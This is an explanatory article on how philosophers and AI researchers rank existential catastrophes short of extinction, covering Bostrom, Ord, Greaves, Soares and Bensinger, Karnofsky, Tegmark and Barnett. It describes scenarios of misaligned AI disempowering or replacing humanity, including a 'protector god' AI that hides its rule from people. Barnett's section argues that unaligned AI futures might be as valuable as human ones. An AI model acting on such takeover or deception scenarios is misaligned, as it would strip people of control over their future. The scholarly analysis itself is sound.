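# How catastrophes from advanced AI that stop short of extinction are ranked

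## What is an existential catastrophe that humanity survives?

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. Human extinction is the best-known case, but the term also covers futures in which people survive. For example, a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want on reflection, could kill everyone. The development of advanced AI could also leave everyone alive, healthy and comfortable, but with AI systems making every important decision and humans permanently unable to influence where civilisation is heading.

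Philosophers who study existential risk can use one term for both futures because they measure a catastrophe mainly by how much future value it destroys. Ord (2020) points out in *The Precipice* that the Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of generations, and that a civilisation able to settle other worlds could have trillions. The deaths of everyone now alive would therefore be a small part of the loss from extinction. An event that spared every life but closed off nearly all the good futures could cause almost as great a loss. Writers in the field disagree about whether comfortable powerlessness would close them off.

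An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and extinction is only one form that catastrophe can take. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* criticizes the way people often say "existential risk" when they mean the risk of extinction. That usage leaves out the existential catastrophes that some people survive.

### Why extinction is the wrong boundary

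Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two reasons not to define existential catastrophe as the end of the human species. First, humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so only a premature end can be the catastrophe. Second, the species as such is not what matters from an impartial point of view. If humans evolved into something else, or AI systems took their place, this need not be a catastrophe, provided that the successors were intelligent and sentient (able to feel), the two properties that she says make humans special. She adds in a footnote that even AI systems that felt nothing could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe if they went on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives went well.

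This argument depends on setting aside any special attachment to human beings. Someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake will not accept that a good successor makes up for the loss. But on the impartial view, the death of all humans is not always an existential catastrophe, so anyone comparing catastrophes has to state what, if anything, comes after humans.

Greaves improves the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, but finds this too narrow as well. Nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently and keep most future people in misery. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. Humanity would survive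 in all three cases, but each could enormously reduce the total wellbeing of the future.

### Bostrom's four classes

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, along with a first list of scenarios. Most later writers start from the definition in his 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause a "permanent and drastic destruction" of what that life could still achieve, which can happen even if humanity survives.

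Potential here means the value of the futures that humanity could still realistically bring about. Two ideas explain why Bostrom and others think it is so large. Technological maturity means having capabilities in production and control over nature that are close to the maximum physically and economically feasible. Present-day civilisation is nowhere near it. Reachable resources are the matter and energy in space that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use. The expansion of the universe carries whole galaxies out of reach every year, but *The Precipice* estimates the relative loss at only about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of these resources. The word "permanent" matters so much in the definition because delay alone destroys very little potential, so a dark age that ends is a far smaller disaster than one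 that never does.

Bostrom classifies existential catastrophes by how far humanity gets toward maturity or beyond it. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity, while in permanent stagnation it survives but never reaches it. Stagnation can occur because civilisation collapses and never recovers, because it repeatedly recovers and collapses, or because progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below what is feasible.

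Flawed realisation is the class that matters most for AI. Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that Bostrom calls "dismally and irremediably flawed". An outcome is dismally flawed if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised, and irremediably flawed if nobody can feasibly fix it afterwards. A dismally flawed outcome can still be pleasant, because it is judged against what humanity could have achieved. Bostrom distinguishes two forms of flawed realisation. In unconsummated realisation, humanity has the mature technology but never puts it to good use. His example is a world in which machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence but the machines have no conscious experience. In ephemeral realisation, things go very well for a while, but the way humanity reached maturity makes later decay inevitable.

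In the remaining class, subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but a later development permanently ruins them.

A future in which humans are comfortable but powerless would most naturally count as flawed realisation, if it is a catastrophe at all. It could also count as permanent stagnation if the AI systems in charge chose to stop technology from advancing.

An observer with no moral opinions could recognise extinction or stagnation by establishing that humans had died out early or that their technology had never matured. Recognising the other two classes, in which a mature civilisation is dismally flawed or its good prospects are ruined, takes a judgement about which things are valuable and how much. Two people might agree on every fact about a galaxy full of busy machines and still disagree about whether it was a triumph or a waste. Assessing most of the AI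 futures in which somebody survives takes this kind of judgement, so better forecasting alone is not enough to rank them.

The descriptive side also involves value judgements. Recognising stagnation requires no moral view, but calling it a catastrophe requires believing that a mature civilisation would be far better than a stalled one. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as saying that a choice to freeze civilisation in its present state would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds that state. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the damage may last a lifetime.

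### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential, where "humanity" means something close to Bostrom's Earth-originating intelligent life. The destruction need not be complete, but Ord requires that "very little remains" and deliberately leaves the exact threshold vague. Convergence Analysis would define it as the destruction of "the vast majority" of that potential, and would classify smaller permanent losses separately, as trajectory changes that are important but not existential. Under either definition, a future that kept half of humanity's potential would not be an existential catastrophe, however large the lost half was in absolute terms.

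Ord sorts catastrophes by the kind of world that permanently results, whereas Bostrom's classes follow the path to technological maturity. Ord lists three outcomes: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), and "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form" (unrecoverable dystopia). He then divides the dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them.

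An undesired dystopia is a world that nobody wants, but it can last if people fail to coordinate their way out of it. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives a toy example from the blogger Scott Alexander. A society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. Each person obeys for fear of the others, so the system endures even though nobody supports it.

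In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want the system. Ord's examples of desired dystopias, which Convergence Analysis reproduces, are worlds that never recognise some major form of harm or injustice and so continue it, worlds that permanently adopt one fundamentalist religion, and worlds in which people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel, without realising that it is less valuable.

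Desired dystopia is the most contestable of these ideas, and much of the argument about comfortable AI futures depends on it. It implies that a catastrophe can happen even if everyone alive is satisfied. A critic may fairly ask who is then entitled to call it a catastrophe. Part of the answer is that people can be mistaken about facts, such as whether their machine successors are conscious. The rest depends on moral theory. According to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of happiness, might consider it a dystopia if everyone lived forever as the most privileged citizens of rich countries live today, because worlds designed for positive experience could contain so much more happiness. A world of unconscious machines is a catastrophe on many theories, but it may not be one for someone whose main concern is to prevent suffering, since nobody in it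 suffers.

A survivable catastrophe also does not have to look like an event. Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which can come long before the harm. Convergence Analysis cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described a gradual failure of AI alignment in which people may never agree that things have gone wrong.

### Loss of what, and judged when?

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. Greaves argues that the word "potential" leaves two choices open, and that similar-sounding definitions can classify the same future differently. In her test case, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. There is about a 1 percent chance that someone will overthrow it, and Greaves asks whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe.

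Whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on the test used. If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, because the best future, in which the regime falls and everything afterwards goes well, is as good as before. If the test is expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability, the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because it has moved nearly all the probability from good futures to terrible ones. If the event is judged by what it actually led to, nobody can know on the day of the takeover. It is about 99 percent likely to be an existential catastrophe, but it will turn out not to have been one if the rebellion succeeds.

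Greaves prefers the test of expected value, and states it as an inequality:

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

E(before) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(after) is its expected value given the event, and E(extinction) is its expected value if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. She leaves the fraction α deliberately vague, suggesting 90 percent but saying she would also accept 50. In an invented example, immediate extinction is worth 0, a free and flourishing future 100, and a lasting dictatorship 2, and the expected value before a takeover is 60. If the takeover leaves a 1 percent chance of the flourishing future and a 99 percent chance of the dictatorship, the expected value falls to about 3. That is a loss of about 57 of the 60 points, or roughly 95 percent, which exceeds even the 90 percent threshold.

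Someone who defines existential catastrophe by lost potential could reply that only realistic futures should count, and that a 1 percent chance is not realistic. Greaves accepts this but notes that "realistic" can only mean "probable enough", which makes the definition depend on probabilities again and brings it closer to expected value. She also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course from now on. This measure fails because it assumes humanity will act well, so it excludes many scenarios that people fear precisely because they don't expect that.

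Judging events after the fact can make a harmless act count as an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road would qualify if it altered who was born later and one of those people founded a permanent tyranny. Judging beforehand avoids this but raises the problem of telling a catastrophe from the news of one. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent while its subjects go on hoping. When they learn the truth, their expectations collapse, even though the catastrophe was the earlier takeover. Her solution is to consider only what an event would cause and disregard what it would reveal.

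She also requires the catastrophe to be permanent, which excludes some terrible events. In another of her cases, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment, then dies, and the world returns to normal. The loss could equal that of extinction, but it would fall outside the definition because it does not lower the value of the rest of the future.

The inequality also sets a minimum loss and no maximum. A future that is worse than immediate extinction loses more than 100 percent of what was at stake, and it carries the same label as one that loses 90. The scale itself assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some moral views deny; Greaves concedes that their adherents would need another benchmark, though they too are likely to regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe. The shared name therefore leaves open how the outcomes compare with each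 other. Six of them recur in the debate:

- Extinction with nothing after it: all humans die, and no other intelligent life from Earth takes their place.
- Replacement by AI: all humans die, and AI systems carry on and use the reachable resources for their own goals.
- Permanent disempowerment: people survive but lose for good any real say over the future.
- Value loss under human rule: people stay in charge but realise only a small part of the value they could have realised.
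- Virtual withdrawal: most people spend their lives in simulated environments and give up projects outside them.
- Vast suffering: the future contains suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth, whether or not humans are still there.

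## What rankings have been published, and by what criteria?

Few writers have ranked all six outcomes in a single list. Most published schemes sort futures into kinds without ranking them, and the rest rank by different criteria. One author may place a future high on a list of dangers because it would be worthless, another because it is likely, so their lists can differ even if they agree about each future.

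### Bostrom's groups and variables

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) measures a risk along three dimensions: scope (the size of the group at risk), intensity (how badly the outcome would affect each member of the group) and probability (the best current estimate of how likely the outcome is). Combining three levels of scope (personal, local and global) with two of intensity (endurable and terminal) gives six categories. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

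Bostrom calls an outcome terminal if it kills its victims or irreversibly cripples them, so that they lose most of their chance of living the kind of life they aspire to. A lifetime prison sentence is terminal for one person, and he lists permanent enslavement alongside genocide. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Because the scheme has only two levels of intensity, endurable and terminal, it can't show whether permanent enslavement is worse than death.

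Bostrom then sorts existential risks into four groups, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate.
- Crunches: human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and longer lives.
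- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arises, but it covers only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises, but it gradually and irrevocably evolves until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree.

Crunches correspond roughly to "permanent stagnation" in Bostrom's 2013 paper, and shrieks to "flawed realisation". These definitions describe what happens in each group but do not rank the groups.

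Bostrom ranks the scenarios within one group, the bangs, roughly by how likely he thinks each is to cause extinction, though he offers the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we may be living in third. Badly programmed superintelligence, an AI system with an enormous intellectual advantage over humans and the wrong goals, comes fourth, ahead of an engineered virus. All these scenarios end in extinction, so the order reflects their probability and doesn't show whether a bang is worse than a shriek.

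Superintelligence may not belong in this group. In Bostrom's example, people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. If the machine counts as intelligent life from Earth, such life has not died out, and the outcome doesn't meet the definition of a bang. This one entry can therefore cover two of the six outcomes: extinction with nothing after it, and replacement by AI.

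In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also considers a risk more serious, other things equal, if it is reasonably probable and if human action could make it much more or less probable. A catastrophe that nobody can influence would rank low on such a list, however terrible it was.

In 2013 Bostrom kept the three variables, renamed intensity "severity" and lengthened the scales. He extended scope to all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable harm to "crushing", which covers both death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. He also allows for a "hellish" level beyond that, for fates worse than death. In the same paper, he judges three other classes of existential catastrophe (stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination) to be "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, because each could destroy a similarly enormous amount of expected value.

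This is a tie rather than a ranking, and it depends on measuring losses from the best feasible future. Suppose that future is worth 1,000 points, a flawed one 20, and extinction 0. Extinction loses 1,000 points and the flawed future 980, so the two look almost equally bad. Measured from extinction, the flawed future is 20 points better, and on an astronomical scale those points could represent billions of good lives.

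### Maxipok and the trouble with pass or fail

If all existential catastrophes are about equally serious, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls this maxipok and offers it as a rule of thumb, not a principle that holds in every situation.

Maxipok sorts futures into two groups and treats all the futures in a group as equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, criticises the rule for ignoring differences among the futures it counts as acceptable. The paper's main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to 0. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in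 more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all future times. Maxipok requires choosing the world government, although it is the worse option.

The paper's general formula shows why. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, counting from the value of a catastrophe as zero. The subscript x stands for the action under consideration and b for a baseline in which one wastes the time or money:

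gain from x = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, the part of the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The term after it is the trajectory impact, the part from making the surviving future better or worse. If a future without the world government is worth 100 and bioterrorism is the only danger, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100, or +1. The trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The world government's overall impact is therefore −4, but only the +1 counts under maxipok.

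Bostrom anticipated part of this objection. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes him as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. The paper calls this sharp division "Dichotomy". If it held, improving a very good or very bad future slightly would gain very little compared with replacing a very bad future with a very good one, so maxipok would be a good guide.

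One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that many sufficiently good civilisations might converge over time on something close to the best course. The paper compares this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough while those farther away escape. A society that had achieved 1 percent of the possible value might then be on its way to 90 percent. In reply, the paper imagines an immortal dictator with complete and stable control of the world. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of a change of heart. Depending on the dictator's wishes, the resulting society could fall anywhere between the worst and the best possible. This reply seems strong against the claim that convergence is inevitable, but weaker against the claim that it is likely, because it doesn't show how often such a dictator would gain control.

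Discussions of AI are particularly likely to treat outcomes as pass-or-fail. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people who expect superintelligence commonly think that outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on one challenge, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). On that view, there would be little reason to rank the failures.

But maxipok also does not distinguish among futures that aren't OK. Suppose two policies each give an 80 percent chance of an OK outcome. Under one, the remaining 20 percent is painless extinction, and under the other it is split evenly between extinction and a future of vast suffering. Maxipok gives no reason to prefer either policy. Dichotomy doesn't help, because it places the bad cluster at low or near-zero value and so leaves out futures far below zero. This is the more serious defect for comparing the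 six outcomes, since most of them aren't OK.

### Seven bins from Strong Utopia to Strong Dystopia

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, published a finer scale in 2022. It has seven bins and classes a future as a dystopia if it is worse than an empty universe, meaning one without conscious beings. They apply the scale to the part of the universe humanity can reach, up to the defended borders of any alien civilisation. The right-hand column of the table below shows the probabilities Soares assigns to the bins if humans never build superintelligence and never meet aliens. He gave them as odds of 10:50:2:5:5:1:~0, which the table converts into rounded percentages.

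| Bin | Definition | Humans alone, no superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95 percent of the future's potential value comes about | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | More is lost, but the future is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations whose people fulfil their potential and rarely suffer pointless harm | 68% |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
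| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of Strong Dystopia | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | under 0.5% |

Soares and Bensinger call the probabilities rough, unstable and off-the-cuff, and say they aren't based on a quantitative model. The column also assumes that humanity goes without superintelligence forever, which Soares considers very unlikely. If that did happen, he gives a 50 percent chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower humanity, a 30 percent chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20 percent chance that humans would keep control. Multiplying that 20 percent by the column's 82 percent for the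 two utopias gives about a 16 percent chance that humans without superintelligence would reach a utopia by their own efforts.

Soares applied the bins to three other scenarios. In one, humanity solves every problem of aiming superintelligence at what humans would ideally want. This scenario ranks near the top almost by definition, and a reader complained that the answer was built into the question. Bensinger replied that he expected most people to agree on the result, and that the question could reveal differences in how they used words such as "good".

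In another scenario, a randomly chosen alien species that has solved its own alignment problem takes over. Soares expects most such futures to be "pretty good" or "meh", and his best guess is that they would on average be much better than an empty universe. How good they are depends heavily on whether the aliens are sentient. He gives odds of only 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many technologically advanced species are sentient, rather than few. He also expects both the best and the worst alien futures to come from conscious species, because their goals are far more likely to involve conscious experience.

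Soares is highly confident that a takeover by misaligned AI would lead to Unconscious Meh, with the reachable universe converted into something like tiny molecular squiggles. One reader was surprised by this confidence and suggested 10 percent for Conscious Meh, 60 percent for Unconscious Meh and 30 percent for Weak Dystopia. The reader argued that training often gives AI systems targets that mean something to humans but aren't what humans really want, such as predicting human behaviour. A system that pursued such a target to the extreme might fill the universe with badly treated minds.

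Soares derives a ranking from the four scenarios. He considers aligned superintelligence drastically better than unassisted humans, unassisted humans probably drastically better than random aliens, and random aliens drastically better than the AI that humanity is likely to build. He is much less sure of the comparison between humans and aliens than of the other two.

The bins differ enormously in width. Strong Utopia covers the top 5 percent of the range between an empty universe and the best possible future, while Weak Utopia can span several orders of magnitude. Soares guesses that a future without superintelligence would be orders of magnitude worse than one with aligned superintelligence, yet he puts most of its probability in Weak Utopia. If such a future kept 1 percent of humanity's potential, it would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, which applies when "very little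 remains", although its inhabitants would live better than almost anyone does today. At the other end, extinction with nothing after it and a universe of squiggles would both fall at or near the dividing line.

The ranking also depends on the reader's values. When a reader asked what "value" meant, Bensinger answered that people should use their own conception of what is good. He thinks "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, is a reasonable rough description of it. Two readers using the same seven bins may therefore place the same outcome in different ones.

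### Karnofsky's order of transitions

A future can also be judged by how the world arrives at it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, does this in *How to make the best of the most important century?*. He expects AI that automates scientific and technological progress to lead to a civilisation spread through the galaxy, and he lists four kinds of transition from worst to best:

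1. Misaligned AI: AI systems with objectives of their own expand through space, and humans or everything they value are sidelined or destroyed.
2. Adversarial technological maturity: AI systems do what people want, but countries or coalitions race to expand and copy themselves before their rivals can, perhaps to the point of war.
3. Negotiation and governance: countries agree on rules beforehand, for example on how many digital people each may create and where.
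4. Reflection: the world delays every irreversible step while people decide together what they want from the future.

Karnofsky dislikes the race between coalitions because a fast and careless party could outnumber the others and determine the future of the galaxy. One bad result would be permanent rule by a single digital person and that person's copies. He adds in a footnote that the order isn't absolute, because some versions of adversarial maturity would be worse than misaligned AI, for example if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

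That footnote shows how much a ranking of transitions can hide. Each transition leads to a range of final states, so Karnofsky's order is a judgement about which range is better on the whole. Misaligned AI might kill everyone, or it might push people aside and leave them alive. For someone who considers comfortable disempowerment a mild loss, misaligned AI's place on the list will depend mostly on how likely it is to end in death. An EA Forum commenter raised a related objection to another of Karnofsky's breakdowns, which sorted outcomes into utopia, dystopia, "middling worlds" and "paperclipping" (a universe that misaligned AI fills with something worthless). Paperclipping is defined by its cause, whereas utopia and dystopia are defined by how good they are. The commenter thought that paperclipping was itself a middling world, and that misaligned AI need not lead to extinction at all.

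### Estimates with numbers

Choosing between a small chance of an excellent outcome and a large chance of a decent one requires knowing how much better the excellent outcome is, which a ranking alone doesn't show. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines such differences using gambles. One future is twice as good as a second if a coin toss between the first and extinction in a few hundred years is exactly as good as having the second for certain.

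An EA Forum contributor argues that aiming for utopia matters more than avoiding doom, because the best outcome would be vastly better than a mediocre one. The estimate assumes total utilitarianism, the view that the best future has the greatest sum of wellbeing, and compares three outcomes. In the first, superintelligence ends human life, which counts as zero. In the mediocre outcome, a superintelligence serves ordinary human values, and 10 billion happy people live around each star in all the reachable galaxies. In the best outcome, an AI system uses all available energy to produce positive experience. The contributor calculates that this would create at least 10^15 times as much wellbeing as the mediocre outcome, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would be worth a thousand times as much as the certainty of the mediocre outcome.

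Readers disputed the arithmetic on several grounds. Population forecasts for the Earth alone already exceed 10 billion, and a superintelligence serving ordinary human values could presumably support far more people than that around each star. Another reader asked what would happen if the chance of the best outcome were below 10^−25. Even if that outcome were 10^15 times as valuable as the mediocre one, it would then contribute less than a ten-billionth of the mediocre outcome's value, so comparing the two also requires a justified estimate of the probability.

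The most damaging objection was that a mediocre outcome might be about half as good as the best one by utilitarian standards, and much more likely. For example, an AI system with mixed goals might devote half the universe to happiness and nearly all of the other half to some other large-scale goal, while leaving a few planets to people who want to live much as they do now. The contributor accepted the point and called the original framework wrong. Instead of estimating how probable a purely utilitarian system is, the contributor now considers how much influence utilitarian values would have on the AI system's goals. The revised framework still favours work on the quality of the future, but it no longer supports the claim that only one extreme outcome counts.

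The estimate also leaves out every future that is worse than nothing. A defender replied that a utilitarian need not worry about 10^30 suffering people in a universe with 10^40 flourishing ones. Another reader, also a utilitarian, answered that such a universe would be extremely awful. They disagree about how to weigh good lives against bad ones, so better estimates of the numbers would not resolve the dispute.

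Some commenters wondered whether extinction should count as zero. The contributor answered that moving the zero point changes no decision as long as the differences between outcomes stay the same. That is correct for choices between gambles, but moving the zero point does change ratios, so "10^15 times better" has meaning only relative to a chosen zero. This is one reason many scales set zero at the empty universe.

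The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2022), in *How should we value various possible long-run outcomes relative to each other*, answered a question from Karnofsky by scoring possible futures. Coherent extrapolated volition gets 9.2. A world that pursues many of the things people consider good gets 8.3, and one that pursues something close to the true good gets 6.2, such as a world that satisfies preferences when only pleasure and pain matter. The median estimate of the future gets 4.4. Bentham's Bulldog describes the scores as intuitions subject to significant revision. They can hardly be proportional to value, since 9.2 is only about twice 4.4 and Bentham's Bulldog argues that the best futures could be immensely better than the rest. The order of the scores is more informative, and it places aiming at many values above aiming at one that is almost right.

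### Yampolskiy and Tegmark on the fate of people

Some schemes start from what happens to people and give less weight to total value. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who doubts that anyone can control superintelligent AI, distinguishes three risks. In an x-risk scenario, everyone dies. In an s-risk scenario, people survive but suffer so much that they would rather be dead. In an i-risk scenario, people live on but lose their purpose because machines do everything better. The "i" comes from *ikigai*, a Japanese word for a reason to live, which Yampolskiy and Soenke Ziesche introduced to AI ethics.

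Yampolskiy's scheme is mainly a classification, although a life that people would rather not live is almost by definition worse for them than death. The ranking of i-risk is less clear. Most people who lost their work and status to machines would presumably still prefer that to dying, and some might welcome it. But on a scale that measures the share of attainable value lost, a future in which humans survive without purpose could rank close to extinction. The scheme also treats the death of all humans as a single outcome, whatever the AI systems do afterwards.

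The physicist Max Tegmark draws finer distinctions in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve "aftermath scenarios". In four of them superintelligence never arrives, because humanity destroys itself by other means, returns to a pre-technological way of life, lives under a surveillance state that bans the research, or forms a society that has abolished property. In "conquerors", AI systems get rid of humans. In "descendants", they also replace humans, but so gently that people regard them as worthy children. In three scenarios an AI rules over living people, as a benevolent dictator whose strict rules most people accept, a protector god that hides its influence so that people feel in control, or a zookeeper that keeps some humans alive in conditions that make them unhappy. A "gatekeeper" AI does little except prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. In the remaining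 two scenarios, people confine a superintelligence and use it as a slave, or share the world with machines under a system of property rights.

Tegmark compares the scenarios by whether humans exist, are in control, are safe and are happy, and whether consciousness exists. He leaves the ranking to his readers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, has put the question to the public in an online survey. Because anyone can choose to respond, the results reflect the preferences of people interested in the subject. They can't represent the views of humanity or establish which future is best.

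His scenarios do show that the order can depend on more than the number of happy lives. "Conquerors" and "descendants" might end with the same machines running the same galaxies, but they differ in whether humans approve of being replaced. The benevolent dictator and the protector god might make people equally happy, but the protector god's subjects are deceived about who is in charge. Someone who cares only about wellbeing will treat the two scenarios in each pair as nearly equal, unlike someone who values consent or honesty for its own sake.

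### The criteria behind the rankings

Six criteria account for most of the differences between these schemes. Four concern how bad an outcome would be: the share of attainable value, the comparison with an empty universe, the number affected and permanence. The other two, probability and what can be done, concern which outcome deserves attention now. A list that mixes badness with priority may rank a moderate but likely loss above a terrible but unlikely one. That order can make sense for someone deciding how to spend a budget, but it doesn't mean the moderate loss is worse. Control, consent and meaning don't have their own rows because most of the schemes count them as part of a future's value.

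| Criterion | What it compares | Where it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attainable value | How close a future comes to the best feasible one | Soares and Bensinger's upper bins; MacAskill | Needs a theory of value, and can make a happy world look like a near-total loss |
| Better or worse than nothing | Whether an empty universe would be preferable | Soares and Bensinger's dividing line | Depends on which beings are conscious and how to weigh suffering against happiness |
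| Number affected | How many people the outcome harms or prevents from existing | Bostrom, as scope | Gives no measure of how badly each one fares |
| Permanence | Whether anyone could later repair the damage | Bostrom, as part of "terminal"; Greaves | Leaves out enormous harms that end |
| Probability | How likely the outcome is | Bostrom, in the order of bangs; Soares's odds | Has no bearing on how bad the outcome is |
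| What can be done | How much action changes the outcome's probability or value | Bostrom; *Beyond Existential Risk* | Varies with the technology and politics of the day |

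## Is a universe run by misaligned AI better or worse than an empty one?

Extinction with nothing after it and replacement by AI both begin with the death of every human, and they hardly differ up to that point. *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova 2026) compares ten ways humanity could end by how much people suffer, whether they consent, whether anyone designed the outcome, whether the decision was legitimate and whether the result is reversible. In this comparison, a misaligned AI system that accidentally destroys humanity and an asteroid both cause great suffering without consent or design, and neither outcome is reversible. They differ only in that legitimacy doesn't apply to an asteroid. Whether a takeover ranks above or below a natural extinction therefore depends mostly on what happens afterwards.

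If an empty universe counts as zero, an AI civilisation with some positive value would rank above natural extinction, one with no value would rank level with it, and one full of misery would rank below it. This ranking assumes that nobody else would have used the reachable resources. If another species or an alien civilisation would have used them well, even a harmless AI civilisation with no value would be worse than extinction, because it would take their place.

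### The case that it would be worth nothing

Nate Soares's seven-bin scale puts nearly all futures run by misaligned AI at or near the value of an empty universe. He thinks misaligned AIs would pursue goals unrelated to anything valuable, and that nobody would be there to experience the result.

The claim about goals conflicts with a common view that humanity should be happy for its AI descendants whatever they choose to do. In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suspects that people hold this view because they picture AI systems as children. He thinks picturing them as corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe maximising some strange counterpart of profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be good. Christiano adds that neither analogy is remotely accurate. The corporate one is useful mainly because it removes the comfort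 of picturing AI systems as children.

Soares supports the claim about experience with a thought experiment. A time machine produces a random series of actions and checks whether a specified result has come about. If it hasn't, the machine resets time and tries another series. If the specified result is a universe full of paperclips, the only history that remains will be one in which the random actions happened to build self-copying factories, defend them and send them to other stars. To an observer, this would look like a brilliant planner overcoming every obstacle, but the machine doesn't plan or learn.

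Nobody can build this machine, so the example shows only that steering the world into a very specific state doesn't, in principle, require conscious experience. A real AI system can't retry the universe, so it would have to model the world and choose among plans, and this kind of computation might involve conscious experience. Soares thinks it need not. In his view, human-style consciousness is a fairly accidental product of our evolutionary history, though he doesn't explain the model of consciousness behind this opinion.

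He also warns against inferring experience from behaviour. If the morally important thing about people were that they silently think "I sneezed" after every sneeze, watching a dog sneeze would tell us very little about whether it had that thought, because sneezing doesn't require it. Soares points out that people readily see minds in stick figures, so their sense that a clever system must be feeling something is weak evidence that it is.

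### The case that it could be worth as much as a human future

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) argues that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer a human civilisation to an AI one. It matters little to them whether an AI system shares human preferences, as long as it can benefit from having its own satisfied. Someone who thinks the human future would be better therefore needs to show that aligned AI systems are more likely either to be conscious or to create other conscious beings.

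Barnett rejects the claim that alignment makes consciousness more likely. Even a system with an arbitrary goal could be conscious and enjoy achieving it. A person's desire for a luxury watch seems to Barnett no nobler than an AI system's desire for a paperclip, yet satisfying it can still improve the person's life. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. This suggests that consciousness evolved more than once, in very different nervous systems. Barnett adds that most scientific theories of consciousness describe forms of information processing that machines could share.

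Barnett finds the claim about creating conscious beings more plausible but still weak. Few people are total utilitarians. Most want to preserve wild habitats, for example, whereas a total utilitarian might prefer to cover them with data centres running enormous numbers of happy digital minds. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption, so conscious AI systems would exist mainly where they were an efficient way to produce goods. The same would hold in an economy that served AI systems' preferences.

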